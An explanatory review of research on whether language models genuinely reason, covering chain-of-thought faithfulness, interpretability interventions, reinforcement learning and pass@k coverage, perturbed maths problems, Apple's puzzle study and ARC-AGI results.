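A low score does not prove that a step was useless when the model wrote it. If a model finds the same value in two ways, changing one may not affect the answer. A check that confirms a correct result should also leave the answer unchanged. A capable model may notice that a 4 should be a 1 and ignore the altered line. The test also requires the model to answer immediately, so it misses any influence a step has on what the model would have written next. Zhao, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not capture every causal path.

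Stronger evidence comes from cases in which the earlier steps contained errors, the model's own check was correct, and the model still gave the wrong answer. When the researchers added a particular pattern to the activations at the check, the model followed the check in up to 51% of these cases. The check contained the information needed to correct the mistake, but the model had not been using it.

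Other experiments found that the text does matter. Chen, Plaat and van Stein copied a few internal features from a run with a chain of thought into a run without one. This made the right answer more probable in a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, but had no reliable effect in one with 70 million. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2024) draws the conclusion in its title from experiments on multi-step arithmetic. Together, these studies suggest that models use some of their written steps and ignore others, often within the same chain of thought.

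### Computation inside the network

A chain of thought can be partly decorative even if the network is doing real work, because some of that work never appears in the text. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, looked for this hidden work using probes, small classifiers that try to read a fact from a network's activations. They trained models on artificial grade-school mathematics problems so that they could control the training data. Before a model wrote its first step, the probes could already identify which quantities the solution would need. However, a probe shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it.

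Changing the activations is a better test. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how internal features affect one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and then produced "Austin". *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* reports that when the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". A model that had memorised a link from Dallas to Austin would not have done this. *ADAG* (2026) describes very similar circuitry in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, so the result is not limited to Anthropic's model.

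The same group at Anthropic studied a medical case in which a pregnant woman has severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen. The model internally activated features for preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy, and used them to choose what to ask next. When the researchers intervened on those features, the model's top question changed to one about appetite, which fits a rival diagnosis involving the bile ducts. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) takes this as a sign of something like understanding, but notes that the graphs used to trace these steps only approximate the model.

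Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) identified a small set of internal patterns, each linked to a word the model might say later. Claude answered 8 when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. When the researchers replaced the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", it answered 6. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the answers about the capital, language, continent and currency to the right ones for China, so several kinds of question drew on the same internal pattern. When the researchers removed these patterns, Claude still wrote fluently and recalled facts from a passage, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

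These interventions show that models can compute an intermediate result without writing it down and then use it. But most of the examples join only two facts, and the most detailed come from the company that makes the model.

### Retrieval or reasoning

Kambhampati accepts that reasoning models work. He hypothesized to Quanta Magazine that they do so by "approximate retrieval", a process between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. On this view, a model has learned from many worked solutions and assembles something similar. The chain of thought adds text to the context that makes a good answer easier to retrieve, as muttering can help someone remember a word, and the literal meaning of that text hardly matters. This would explain why dots and shuffled traces can help, and why models have improved most in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the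 answers used in training.

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) also argue, in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, that a request to think step by step makes a model imitate the way people set out their reasoning, and that this form of text is associated with correct solutions in the training data. That may well be how models come to write this way, but it doesn't settle what the network computes as it does so, since a person can also learn long division by imitation and then carry it out.

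Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disagrees. He told Quanta Magazine that "the model is reasoning like a human would", and pointed to the chain of thought that OpenAI released with a proof from May 2026. That release was a summary that two experts had rewritten with the help of another model, so outsiders cannot use it to check whether the proof depended on the steps. Bubeck also dismisses Apple's 2025 study of failures on puzzles, attributing the failures to a training quirk in models that are now obsolete.

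The two views predict different results on unfamiliar problems. If a model retrieves its answers, its accuracy should fall as problems become less like its training text, even if they take no more steps to solve. If it reasons, accuracy should depend mainly on the number and difficulty of the steps. People also do worse on unfamiliar problems, so the strength of the evidence for retrieval depends on how far accuracy falls.

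The maze experiments fit retrieval better. A model trained on traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens solved 67.8% of new mazes that needed traces of that length, but only 16.2% of those that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens. If it had learned the algorithm and made errors at a constant rate per token, it should have solved about 48% of the longer ones. But the model was very small and was trained only on mazes.

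The equation problems fit the reasoning account better. They use random numbers and made-up variable names, so the model cannot have stored the answers, and Brauer and colleagues could read the value of *y* from DeepSeek V3's activations in 82% of the problems it got right. A defender of approximate retrieval could reply that the model retrieved a familiar procedure and filled in the numbers. The disagreement would then be more about how general the procedure is than about whether the model computes anything.

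A model may also use an intermediate concept for some tasks and not for others. When Anthropic's researchers replaced the internal pattern for "Spanish" with "French" while Claude read a Spanish passage, Claude said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language. When asked to continue the passage, it bypassed the altered concept and carried on in fluent Spanish.

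A more decisive experiment would give a model long problems unlike any in its training data, change one intermediate result in its chain of thought, and let it continue. A model that reasons from its text should either carry the changed value through correctly or point out the error. If the text only helps the model recall its training data, later lines should often not follow from the changed value. Researchers would need to repeat this on familiar problems with the same number of steps, and check the activations for a corrected value that the model had not written down. They can do all of this on open models such as Kimi, but only the companies have the chains of thought and activations of the systems behind the most impressive results.

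## Whether reinforcement learning adds new reasoning ability

The reinforcement learning behind reasoning models mostly uses checkable rewards, in which a program marks the model's answers. This training clearly raises scores, but researchers disagree about whether it gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more often.

### How the training works

The developer needs problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics with a known result or code with tests. For each problem, the model writes several solutions, often 8 or 16. The program gives a solution a reward *r* of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. In GRPO, a widely used version of the method, the training program then compares each reward with the others for the same problem:

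$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

It adjusts the parameters to make tokens in solutions with a positive *A* more probable and tokens in solutions with a negative *A* less probable. The model then writes new solutions, and the cycle repeats.

If two of eight solutions are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right solution gets 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are wrong, they all have the same reward and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method can therefore only reward solutions that the model already sometimes finds. When a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a group of eight has less than a 0.1% chance of containing a right answer.

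This does not settle the dispute, because training on one problem also changes how the model handles others. A model that practises two-step problems may start to solve three-step problems occasionally, and training can then reward those solutions.

### Success within many attempts

To find out what a model can do at all, researchers let it try each problem many times. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

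$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

The table shows two invented problems before and after training.

| Problem | *p* before | *p* after | pass@256 before | pass@256 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2% | 60% | 99.4% | 100% |
| Second | 1% | 0% | 92.4% | 0% |
| Average | 1.5% | 30% | 95.9% | 50% |

Training has made the model reliable enough to be useful on the first problem, which it could already solve, but it can no longer solve the second. On average, a single attempt is now 20 times as likely to succeed, while the share of problems the model can solve within 256 attempts has nearly halved.

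### Yue's comparison

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before reinforcement learning, called base models, with the same models after it. On six mathematics benchmarks, they tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a LLaMA model with 8 billion, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. They also ran tests on code and on problems with images.

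The trained models solved more problems when allowed one attempt at each, but the base models solved more when allowed tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

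Yue and colleagues also followed a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model through training. These are its scores on competition problems that were not in the training set.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the benefit came in the first 150 steps, with almost no loss of coverage. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4. When the researchers compared six training algorithms on the same problems, three left pass@256 level with the base model or slightly above it. Their own results suggest that the loss of coverage depends on how a developer trains the model and when they stop.

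Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models' reasoning already existed in the base models. As evidence, they showed that a base model assigned high probability to its trained version's solutions, though they checked only two problems this way. They contrasted reinforcement learning with distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger one. A distilled Qwen model beat its base model at every number of attempts.

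### How solid the crossovers are

The two curves in such a comparison can cross by chance. Chen Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, tested nine trained models, including four from Yue's study, at the usual limits on answer length. The curves crossed for all four of those, but only one crossing met Yang's statistical standard, and none did after correction for the number of tests. This is weak evidence that the losses were not real, because they were only about two points and the tests could easily miss losses that small.

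The limit on answer length also affects whether the curves cross. For one base model and its trained version, they crossed with a limit of 32,000 tokens but not with 8,000. At the lower limit, the base model ran out of space in 31% of its attempts and the trained version in 12%. Chen Yang then tested four trained models at the higher limit on 1,060 new competition problems. Two models with 1.5 billion parameters were clearly ahead of their base model on the first attempt but about two points behind it with 128 attempts. Two models with 7 billion parameters showed no clear loss.

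Although the losses were small, results on individual problems changed a lot. The 1.5-billion-parameter base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other not at all. It kept giving the same wrong answer on 2–3% of the problems the base model could solve, and these problems accounted for the whole loss. It solved most other hard problems several times as often as before.

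### Lucky guesses

A model can reach the right final answer through bad reasoning, and more attempts give it more chances to get lucky. Answers in the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt as successful only if the answer was correct and the written reasoning was valid. They had a smaller language model judge each chain of thought several times. By this measure, the trained version of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model stayed ahead of the base model up to 1,024 attempts on AIME 2024 and 2025. The two models differed little on two easier benchmarks, and training brought no improvement on Minerva.

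Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection and read some solutions themselves. They could clearly judge six of the hardest AIME problems the base model had solved, and five of those had at least one sound solution. Guessing therefore explains some of the base models' success, but probably not most of it. The judge in Wen's study may also have rejected sound solutions that skipped steps, which would lower the score of a base model that writes less carefully.

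### Longer training and different objectives

In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia argued that earlier experiments had stopped training too soon. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual, with measures to keep its solutions varied, and reported that it learned to solve puzzles its base model could not.

Four of the ProRL researchers later helped to retest the model for *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025). The team gave it thousands of attempts at many of the questions, which covered mathematics, science, code and puzzles. The second version of ProRL solved 48 questions that the base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model solved. Accuracy on a single attempt can be misleading. On a graph-colouring task, the first version of ProRL was right 96% of the time and the base model 12%, but both solved every question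 within 2,048 attempts. On three other puzzle tasks, ProRL still led at the largest number of attempts.

A question that the base model never solves in 8,192 attempts could still have a success rate of up to about 0.04%. Some of the 48 gains may therefore be abilities that the base model already had but showed too rarely to observe. Some of the 175 losses may likewise be abilities that remain after training but have become too rare to observe.

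The losses may reflect the training objective more than a limit on what a model can learn. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, note that a problem the model solves once in eight attempts already has a pass@256 of nearly 100%, so further training on it cannot raise that figure but can narrow the range of solutions the model writes. In their own run, the model began to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it stopped solving a larger number of others. They also trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, where the updates had no correct solution to reinforce and could only make wrong ones less likely. With this training, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

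Other teams changed the training objective. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports better pass@k than the base model in 7 of 8 comparisons, and *CurveRL* (2026) in 9 of 10, while standard GRPO lowered pass@k in the same experiments. A fall in pass@k is therefore a common side effect of the standard method that developers can largely avoid.

### Combining known skills

A model might also gain a new ability by combining skills it already has. The evidence looks contradictory, partly because researchers trained models on different things. In *OMEGA* (2025), models practised separate mathematical skills. They often scored above 69% on each, but in almost all cases failed on problems that needed two together. In *Composition-RL* (2026), researchers trained models on chains of problems, where the answer to one problem was an input to the next. Models trained on chains of two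 problems did much better on chains of three, and one with 8 billion parameters scored 74%, compared with 46% after ordinary training. Models seem to learn to combine skills when the training rewards it.

Park, Kaur and Arora studied Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025). The trained models solved problems with more numbers than they had seen in training, and problems whose calculations had a new structure. The models had more difficulty when the steps formed one long chain than when the work split evenly into two parts.

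A model can learn to apply a method to longer problems without being able to invent a new one. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) trained versions of a small Qwen model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards from the start, backwards from the result, or either way at random. They then used reinforcement learning to train each version on longer puzzles of two types, each suited to one method. Models first trained on one method levelled off at 50–60% accuracy, while those trained on both soon learned which to use and reached at least 95%. None of the models trained on one method discovered the other, although using it would have increased their reward.

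### Sudden gains during training

The clearest evidence for new abilities comes from tasks on which the base model fails completely. For *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) invented a programming language for puzzles based on an old video game about sorting robots, so no model could have seen it in pretraining. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Ordinary reinforcement learning did not improve the model, because no solution earned a reward.

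The researchers then gave the model credit for each test its program passed, for about 100 steps, before switching to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 more steps the model solved less than 1% of puzzles, and then its success rate suddenly rose to nearly 100%.

A jump like this can come from steady improvement, as with the exact-match scores of 2022. If the success rate began at 0.01% and doubled every 70 steps, it would stay below 1%, too low to see on an ordinary graph, for about 465 steps. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) gives another reason for the delay. While complete solutions are rare, most rewards go to lucky guesses, which teach the model little. Once the model can earn rewards with sound solutions, it improves quickly.

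However abrupt the change was, the model learned to do something its base model had failed to do in 12,800 consecutive attempts. It needed partial credit to do so, though, and most mathematics problems offer none. The difficulty of the training problems matters too. In controlled experiments, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found real gains in pass@128 only when those problems were slightly harder than the ones in pretraining.

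### Old abilities, new ones, or both

Researchers have shown that reinforcement learning can both add new abilities and make better use of old ones, but on ordinary benchmarks most of the gain comes from old abilities. The broadest check, Shan Yang's *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), compared 20 trained models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters with their base models on physics and mathematics. When answers had to fit in 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change came from how often a model finished within the limit. When the base model had enough space to finish, most of the gain came from getting a larger share of finished answers right.

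The share of problems a trained model could solve was at most 2.1 points higher than its base model's on any test set. Shan Yang checked 144 physics problems that only the trained models seemed able to solve, and only five still fit that description after more attempts and a closer reading. These models had all started from base models that could already write long chains of thought, often through distillation, so there may have been less left to learn.

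The studies that found new abilities mostly used tasks very different from the pretraining text, and several also gave partial credit or chose the difficulty of the tasks carefully. The models compared here had at most 32 billion parameters, so it is still unclear how much new ability comes from the far larger training runs at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Why a forecaster cares and a developer may not

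For a developer whose users see a single answer, raising the success rate from 2% to 60% turns a useless feature into one that might work, and it hardly matters whether the ability is new. But 60% is still poor when every attempt has to succeed, which is what pass^k measures. Coverage matters more to developers who can check answers automatically, as with code. They could keep sampling the base model until an answer passes, but that would take 50 attempts on average, compared with fewer than two after reinforcement learning.

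If reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more frequent, forecasters can sample the pretrained model many times before the training starts to see roughly what the training could bring out. Repeated sampling, as in PassUntil, would then give early warning of a harmful ability that appears once in 10,000 attempts.

This would have failed on Sun's puzzles. A safety team that tested the base model 128 times on each puzzle would have seen no correct solutions, yet after a few hundred training steps the model solved nearly all of them. To foresee that, the team would also have had to ask what partial progress a developer could reward and whether the model was already making any.

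## Tests that alter familiar problems

To find out whether a model has learned a general method or is retrieving similar problems from its training text, researchers take problems it solves well, change something that should not matter, and test it again.

### What a failure can mean

A model that has learned a method for solving a problem should do equally well when researchers change the names and numbers or add an irrelevant detail. Similarly, a pupil who has learned to multiply can work out how many eggs are in 3 boxes of 12 and how many pencils are in 4 boxes of 15, while a pupil who has only memorised the first answer can't work out the second.

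A failure on an altered problem is hard to interpret, because the solver may know the method and still get the answer wrong. New numbers can make the arithmetic harder. An added irrelevant detail can mislead a solver who assumes that every detail matters, as it usually does in school mathematics. A longer problem gives even a careful solver more chances to make a mistake.

A failure on an altered problem is better evidence of pattern matching if the problem is no harder than the original and the wrong answer would have been right for the original. Controls also help, such as adding a harmless sentence of the same length as the misleading one. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks AI researchers should adapt the methods psychologists use to study babies and animals, according to Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026).

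### New names and numbers

The best-known test of this kind is *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple took 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, and turned them into templates whose names and numbers could be changed. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the same 100-question test, and tested 25 models on them.

Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions, and changing the numbers hurt more than changing the names. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, fell from 85% on the original questions to an average of 80.7% on the new ones. The strongest models' scores hardly changed. GPT-4o went from 95% to 94.9%, and OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-mini rose from 93% to 94.5%.

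Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected that some of the original questions had leaked into the training data. They also saw the variation between versions as a sign of fragile reasoning, since Google's Gemma2-9B scored more than 12 points higher on its best version than on its worst. But chance alone is enough to explain this variation. Gemma averaged 79%, and a solver with a fixed 79% chance of getting each question right would typically show a gap of about 18 points between its best and worst scores on 50 tests of that length.

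The drops are also less certain than they look. A score of 85% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so Phi-3-mini's drop of 4.3 points could easily be chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues used a test that treats the original score as exact. They acknowledge that their results would not be significant under the test their critics prefer, which allows for error in both scores.

Longer problems caused much bigger drops in accuracy in the weaker models. In one template, about the cost of a phone call, the researchers added another change in the price per minute and then a discount on large bills. With two such additions per problem, Gemma2-9B fell from 79.1% to 41.8% and GPT-4o from 94.9% to 88.0%, while o1-preview stayed above 90%. The longer problems are harder, so these drops are better evidence of how many conditions a model can handle than of whether it had memorised the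 originals.

### The irrelevant clause

Mirzadeh and colleagues then added clauses that sound relevant but don't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and a LLaMA 3 model subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

| Model | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause |
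|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-27B | 88.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% |

These drops are far too large to be due to chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that models turn statements into operations without understanding them, because similar statements in the training data usually required an operation. In one of their examples, which is hard to explain any other way, a shopper buys school supplies at current prices, and the problem mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. The model o1-preview subtracted 10% and answered $261.90 instead of $291.

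Other examples are less clear. One problem asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The donation doesn't affect the intended answer, but a person might reasonably think the question was about the food left over. Mirzadeh and colleagues compare the models with a schoolchild who understands mathematics, but they did not give the problems to any schoolchildren, so we don't know how many would have been misled by the same clauses.

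*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) adds the missing controls. Claude Opus 4.7 proposed new irrelevant clauses for the templates, and the researchers compared these with filler sentences of the same length. Filler without digits did not measurably reduce accuracy. For models that wrote out their reasoning, accuracy fell by about 5 points when the filler contained the same number as the irrelevant clause, and by about twice as much with the irrelevant clause itself. Some of the drop therefore comes from the extra number and the rest from how the model interprets the clause, rather than from the added length.

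Reasoning models resist such distractions better than ordinary models, but not completely. *DAGGER* (2026) reports tests on Bengali word problems. On one set, distractions cut the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters from 53.7% to 13.0%. Reasoning models lost 14 to 20 points and wrote about five times as many tokens as ordinary ones. These drops are probably larger than those of leading models in English, because the best of the reasoning models had only 8 billion parameters and Bengali makes up a small part of most training data.

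### Apple's puzzles

Mirzadeh and several of the same colleagues went on to test reasoning models on puzzles whose difficulty they could control. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four:

- In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a spare peg and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one.
- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row swap sides by sliding into the one empty space or jumping over a checker of the other colour.
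- In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks by moving only the top ones.

A program checked every move, so the researchers could see where a solution went wrong. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and compared the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek V3, which has the same base model. They also measured the accuracy of o3-mini and a smaller DeepSeek model. For each puzzle size, they analysed 25 attempts per model, with a limit of up to 64,000 tokens.

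On easy puzzles, the ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the reasoning models were clearly ahead. Beyond a certain puzzle size, which varied by model and puzzle, all the models scored close to zero. Shojaee and colleagues called this a collapse. As puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, even though they had plenty of tokens left.

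The chains of thought followed a similar pattern. On easy puzzles, Claude often found the right solution early and then wasted tokens exploring wrong ones. On medium puzzles, it usually found the solution late, after several wrong attempts. On the hardest puzzles, it found no right solution and often stuck with an early mistake.

In one experiment, Shojaee and colleagues put the method for solving Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so that the model only had to carry it out. Accuracy did not improve, and it still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. Critics objected that every model already knows how to solve Tower of Hanoi, so an explanation adds nothing. The researchers then repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, and got much the same result.

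### Output limits and impossible crossings

The method for Tower of Hanoi is simple. To move *n* discs, move the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest disc to its destination, and then move the other *n* − 1 on top of it. The number of moves *M* is therefore

$$M(n) = 2M(n-1) + 1, \qquad M(1) = 1$$

which gives

$$M(n) = 2^n - 1$$

In the Tower of Hanoi, each extra disc roughly doubles the length of the solution without making the method harder. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, estimates that a model needs about ten tokens to write down each move.

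| Discs | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

With a limit of 64,000 tokens, no model could write out the solution for 13 discs or more, but Apple's team counted these cases as failures. In someone else's rerun, a model wrote that it was stopping to keep the answer short. When Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the moves for 15 discs, they wrote correct ones in under 5,000 tokens. He ran only a few trials, and the program is a standard exercise that probably appeared many times in the models' training data.

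Lawsen also found that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible. Six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three people, so a model got no credit for correctly answering that these puzzles had no solution.

Apple's team accepted part of this and, in a revised version, removed the Tower of Hanoi cases above 12 discs and the River Crossing cases with six or more pairs. But they pointed out that the collapse begins much earlier, at seven or eight discs, where the list of moves takes up only a small part of the limit. With eight discs, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, which stopping early cannot explain. In River Crossing, the models mostly failed from three pairs on, and the three-pair puzzle takes 11 moves.

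The revised results answer the objection about output limits, but they do not show that the models lacked a method. Someone who knows how to solve Tower of Hanoi can still make a mistake in a list of 255 moves, especially without seeing the discs. The River Crossing result is better evidence of pattern matching. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the 31-move Tower of Hanoi but failed at the 11-move crossing, and Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger crossing puzzles are rare on the web. However, familiarity may not be the only difference, because each move in Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, while River Crossing requires a search among several possible moves.

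### Later tests of the collapse

In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) had a model play Tower of Hanoi one move at a time through a software tool, seeing the result of each move before choosing the next. This should help if models fail because they lose track of the discs, but performance still collapsed at puzzles no larger than before. As the puzzles grew, the model's choices also moved further from both perfect play and random play, which suggests that it was consistently following a wrong pattern.

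*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion from a different version of the puzzle. The models had to write the first moves for ten discs whose labels were shuffled, so that 3 might be larger than 7 and a memorised list of moves would be useless. Accuracy again collapsed as the number of moves grew, but it followed the curve expected if small random errors accumulated. The paper concludes that reasoning had not failed. That may be true for a puzzle of fixed size, but errors also seem to become more frequent as discs are added. A model that usually made its first mistake around move 40, regardless of the number of discs, would finish the 31-move puzzle only about half the time, but Claude almost always finished it.

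These errors do not come from the random choice of tokens. When Apple's team made DeepSeek-R1 always pick the most probable token, its success rate at eight discs fell to zero from 18.2% with ordinary sampling.

OpenAI's Bubeck, who attributes Apple's results to a quirk of older models, told Quanta Magazine that models from GPT-5.5 onward do not have the problem. He may well be right, given how much models have improved since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but he cited no rerun of the puzzles and said it would be interesting to revisit them. Kambhampati agrees that newer models last longer before they fail. But he thinks Apple found the limit of how far training had taught the models to follow steps, and that more examples and better reward signals have raised that limit without teaching most models the algorithm.

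Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google whose lab had results similar to Apple's, wants a system to "apply an algorithm reliably, regardless of whether you call [it] reasoning or not". This standard is stricter than the one most critics of the Apple study use. A model could show that it has learned the method for Tower of Hanoi by explaining it perfectly and writing a program for it, but it would still fail Linzen's test if it then made an illegal move at step 40.

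### Right answers from the wrong rule

A model can also solve the original problem in a way its designers did not intend. François Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), published in 2019, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid.

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, a Santa Fe Institute study, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) used ConceptARC, a simpler set of 480 puzzles on 16 concepts, such as inside and outside. They asked o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 for both the new grid and the rule in words. In most tests, the models received each grid as a table of numbers that stood for colours.

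o3 got 75.6% of the grids right when it could use Python, and people got 73%. The researchers then read the rules. About 27% of o3's right answers came with a rule that was wrong or relied on something other than the intended concept, compared with about 7% for people. In one puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the numbers that occurred least often, sort them and take the second smallest. This happened to work, but it treats the arbitrary numbers for the colours as if their order meant something.

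The gap between o3 and people may be smaller than it looks. The researchers could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave for right answers, and if all of those were unintended too, the human figure would be about 26%. People also saw pictures instead of tables of numbers, so they could not have used the same shortcut. Beger and colleagues accept that people might have used it if they had seen the numbers. They object to treating a high score as proof of humanlike abstraction, and the results support their objection.

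A model's stated rule might not be the one it used, but the output grid matched the stated rule in over 90% of the cases checked. When the models saw pictures, the mismatch was reversed. o3 stated the intended rule in 40.0% of puzzles but produced the right grid in only 29.2%, so its grid score understated how often it had grasped the rule.

If a model relies on a shortcut, it should fail on further examples of the same rule. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,600 new puzzles, each with ten test grids instead of the usual one to three. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of all test grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%.

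That is poor consistency, but if the model had an independent 63.5% chance of solving each grid, it would solve all ten in only about 1% of puzzles. It must therefore have applied the right rule consistently in some puzzles, and in many others either used a partly right rule or made mistakes applying the right one.

Three examples may be too few to determine a rule. Mondorf and colleagues trained a network with only 18 million parameters from scratch on the three examples from every puzzle, and it solved all ten test grids for 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples per puzzle, it did so for 58.3%, more than any of the large models, which had seen only three.

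The researchers also found some abstraction inside Qwen3.5-27B. In its middle layers, puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, produced similar activations even when the grids looked different. A puzzle's activations were closer to those of a puzzle with the same operation than to those of one with a different operation 73% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The figure was still nearly 72% when they compared only puzzles that looked alike. They have not yet tested whether changing these activations changes the model's answers.

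### The ARC-AGI scores

ARC Prize, the organisation that runs Chollet's tests, now calls the original test ARC-AGI-1 and has added two harder versions. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of small video games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things.

Models at first failed almost completely on ARC-AGI-3. In the spring, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, while people scored 100%, according to ddxgz's blog post *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. By July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In November, GPT-6.2 scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize. The best models from Google and Anthropic were within three points of it on all three tests. Smaller models are far behind on ARC-AGI-3's games. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash,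 for example, scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 but 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3.

Part of the rise came from how the tests were run. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% in July because the official software discarded its reasoning after every move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that when the model could keep its reasoning and summarise old material, it completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. ARC Prize replied that it uses the same settings for every company to keep the comparison fair. In September it scored GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software adapted to OpenAI's system, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

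As with the 15-disc tower, the low scores reflected the set-up as well as the model. A person who forgot every thought after each move would also do badly at an unfamiliar game.

Systems small enough to run offline have improved too. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the competition's winner scored 91.25% on hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner.

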